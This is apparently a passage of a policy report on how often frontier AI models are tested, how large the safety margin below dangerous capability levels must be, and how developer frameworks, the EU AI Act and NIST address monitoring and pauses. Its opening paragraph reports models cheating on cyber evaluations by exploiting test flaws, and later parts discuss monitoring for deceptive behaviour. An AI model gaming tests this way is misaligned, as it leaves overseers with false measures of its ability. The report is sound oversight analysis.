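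Any sudden rise in scores also needs a check for cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model can score highly by exploiting a flaw in the test, without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so someone has to read the transcripts of successful runs before treating the rise as a jump in capability.

The first success by a closed model is an early warning about open models, which anyone can run without safeguards. AISI found that the best open models of mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability. If the same lag follows GPT-6 Astra's release, comparable open models would arrive between January and April 2027, and Haigh also expects them in 2027. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the recent jumps on this schedule, but a defender who waits for one to complete Zero Energy will lose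 those months of preparation.

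## Test intervals and safety margins in developers' frameworks and in law

Developers test their models only at intervals and need time to build safeguards, so the score that triggers a warning has to be well below the dangerous level. The distance between the two is the safety margin.

### How large the margin has to be

Suppose a model scores just below the warning threshold, so the developer does nothing until the next test. The margin then has to cover growth before that test, a possible jump, any ability that the tests fail to draw out, and further growth while the developer prepares safeguards:

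margin = g × (I + P) + J + E

Here g is the expected growth per year, I is the interval between tests and P is the preparation time, both in years. J is the jump to allow for, and E is the gap between the model's measured and actual capabilities.

Two of these figures come from Anthropic's capability index. Its trend up to Opus 4.6 was 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. Testing every six months therefore adds 6.8 points to the margin, and allowing for a jump of the same size adds 5.8, or about five months of ordinary growth. If safeguards also take three months to prepare (3.4 points) and tests understate ability by 3 points, the margin is 19.0 points. A developer that considered a score of 200 dangerous would have to set its warning at 181, which the trend would reach about 17 months earlier.

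| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Total margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.6 | 25.8 |
| 6 months | 6.8 | 19.0 |
| 3 months | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 13.3 |

Testing every month instead of twice a year reduces the margin by about 30%. Even daily tests would leave it above 12 points, because a jump can arrive with a single new model, every test may miss the same hidden ability, and safeguards take just as long to build however often the developer tests. To shrink the rest of the margin, a developer has to get better at drawing out a model's abilities, test checkpoints during training or prepare safeguards in advance.

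Faster progress also makes an old margin too small. If growth doubled, roughly as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, the margin in the example would have to be 29.2 points. To keep the margin at 19.0 points, the developer would have to test about every six weeks.

The jump is the least certain input, because developers can't predict the size of the next jump from a single past one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment. Nobody knows which index score corresponds to a particular dangerous ability either. A developer with enough past scores to estimate growth could apply the same formula to a narrower measure, such as partial progress on a simulated cyberattack.

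### The fourfold rule of 2023

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, measured the interval between tests in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. The company had to test its models again after each fourfold increase, or after three months of other improvements such as fine-tuning. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level.

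A model just under the warning line could therefore grow fourfold in effective compute before the next compute-based test, leaving a factor of only 1.5 for everything else. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, the fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months, and growth would use up the remaining factor of 1.5 in just over two more.

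In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to test more often but less thoroughly. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged finishing one round of tests three days late and using tests in one domain that were not designed to establish the buffer. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but wrote that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The capability jump at Mythos Preview makes the need for such predictions more urgent.

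In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its policy and replaced the compute rule with Risk Reports, which it now publishes every three to six months. The first policy had also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now commits to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, though it may still choose to pause in others.

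### Three current frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). None of the three gives a number for the safety margin.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a new assessment | Three to six months since the last report; a much more capable public model; an internal model that poses much greater risk | A new frontier model; a major change in how people can use a model; an update with an unexpectedly large gain | The first outside release of a frontier model; a later version whose gains could undermine the earlier risk judgment |
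| Warning level | Capability thresholds described in words | Preset scores on automated tests, which indicate "High" or "Critical" capability | "Alert thresholds" set ahead of each critical level |
| Does internal use count? | Yes, for misalignment and automated research | Yes, for major agents, and during development if forecasts suggest severe risk | Yes, for high-risk uses, where the concern is misalignment or automated research |
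| What must follow | A published risk analysis, sometimes with outside review | High: safeguards before release. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Closer analysis and a response plan; at a critical level, a documented safety case before release |

Google DeepMind comes closest to the calculation above. It designs alert thresholds to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. But it may respond to an alert by moving the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable if a test has proved too easy, but repeated moves could use up the safety margin. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside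 accountability.

Tests can miss some of a model's abilities, so OpenAI treats the results of any single round as a lower bound. It tests versions of the model that rarely refuse and gives them the best tools available. In August 2026 it also acted before it was certain that a model had crossed a threshold. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent.

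"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger, because waiting for proof would have used up part of the safety margin. But OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, as High. If Astra had already reached Critical, the High rating had given OpenAI little time to prepare.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is probably due to AI's own contribution. Observing a doubling takes a long time. Even a year of data did not settle whether the company's pace had doubled, so the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it.

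Counting expected progress creates a safety margin, but Anthropic had narrowed the threshold in July. It no longer applies if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue without accelerating. But the company could come to depend heavily on AI for research before the threshold is met.

### Monitoring duties in the European Union

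The EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, after deployment. Providers must set up a monitoring system, collect and analyse performance data, and use the findings in their risk management (Gauci, 2026, *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*). They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. As adopted, its duties for most high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

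The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

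The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to carry out a full risk assessment before release, run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain date or amount of training compute, and monitor models after release. For their most capable models, they normally send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. At the old trend, the index would rise 6.8 points in that time.

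The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. These resemble the terms in the formula, but each company chooses the size of its margin. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for the Code and California's frontier AI law, still based on the Preparedness Framework.

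The EU rules mainly cover models that a company places on the European market. A model used only for the developer's own research can fall largely outside them, although a capability jump may appear first in such a model.

### What NIST found missing

A legal duty to monitor does not ensure that the monitoring works. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the findings of Rao and colleagues, who reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They found that best practices, validated methods and common terminology were still at an early stage. (Gauci goes slightly further and writes that no validated methods exist.)

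The difficulties they list include detecting drift, keeping logs across distributed infrastructure and recognising deceptive behaviour. Organisations also share too little information about incidents, data and the components of their models. It is still unclear how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods.

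A provider could therefore have a complete monitoring plan without knowing whether it would detect a serious fault. Regulators could judge such plans more easily if they asked providers to state the smallest change each plan would reliably detect, as Kaplan did for his test. With 200 graded tasks before and after each update, the smallest detectable change is a fall of about 12 points, which few regulators would accept for a medical system.

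### Staged access and pauses

Staged access limits the harm if the safety margin turns out to be too small, because fewer people are exposed while the developer looks for faults that its tests missed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, practical work by employees, and release to outside users. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI also paused limited internal use of a long-running model in 2026 after seeing failures that its evaluations had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

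A small early stage, like a small simulation, mostly reveals common faults. If employees give a model 50,000 tasks, a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks has only a 39% chance of occurring even once.

Staged access also gives less protection against risks that arise inside the company, because internal use comes first. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework for doing so.

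A developer needs a smaller margin if it stops training and releasing more capable models until the safeguards are ready. It can then drop the growth during preparation from the formula, and the margin in the example falls from 19.0 to 15.6 points. This works only if the developer does pause when the alarm goes off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats willingness to hold a model back, or a legal duty to do so, as one of the things that determine how dangerous AI will be.

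According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei's company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general release of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse. If a new model advances the frontier, the company also bars its use in research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

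At the old trend, the index rises about half a point during a 14-day wait and about 3.4 points during a 90-day wait, as much as in the three months of preparation in the example. But such a wait is weaker than a pause, because people and older models can keep developing the successor.

### The case against tight thresholds

A wide margin means most warnings come long before any danger. In the example, the trend reaches the warning level 17 months early. If each warning required the strictest safeguards, a developer might restrict harmless models for more than a year.

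Those safeguards can be expensive and delay work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment, after the concern about Astra and an earlier security incident. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and wrote that securing its research systems had caused great cost and delay. Staff may also dismiss alarms that are too frequent, or raise the threshold for triggering them.

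Competition makes delay harder for developers to accept. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk has not meaningfully increased.

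The objection about cost is weaker if an early warning triggers only cheap measures. When a model scores 19 points below the dangerous level, the developer could run deeper tests, start building safeguards and switch to monthly testing. Once the safeguards are ready, the margin still needed is 1.1 + 5.8 + 3 = 9.9 points. Expensive restrictions could then wait until about nine months before the trend reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI already follows its automated tests with more thorough "deep dives" when it needs more evidence.

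Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

The objection about competition is harder to answer. A false alarm mainly hurts the developer, while a missed danger can harm everyone, so a company acting alone has a reason to set its thresholds too high. Shared legal rules would reduce that pressure. But Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan relies too much on the regulator and would let established laboratories write rules that keep out competitors. National rules also do not bind foreign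 developers. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so repeated 90-day waits could use up much of that lead unless China accepted similar limits.
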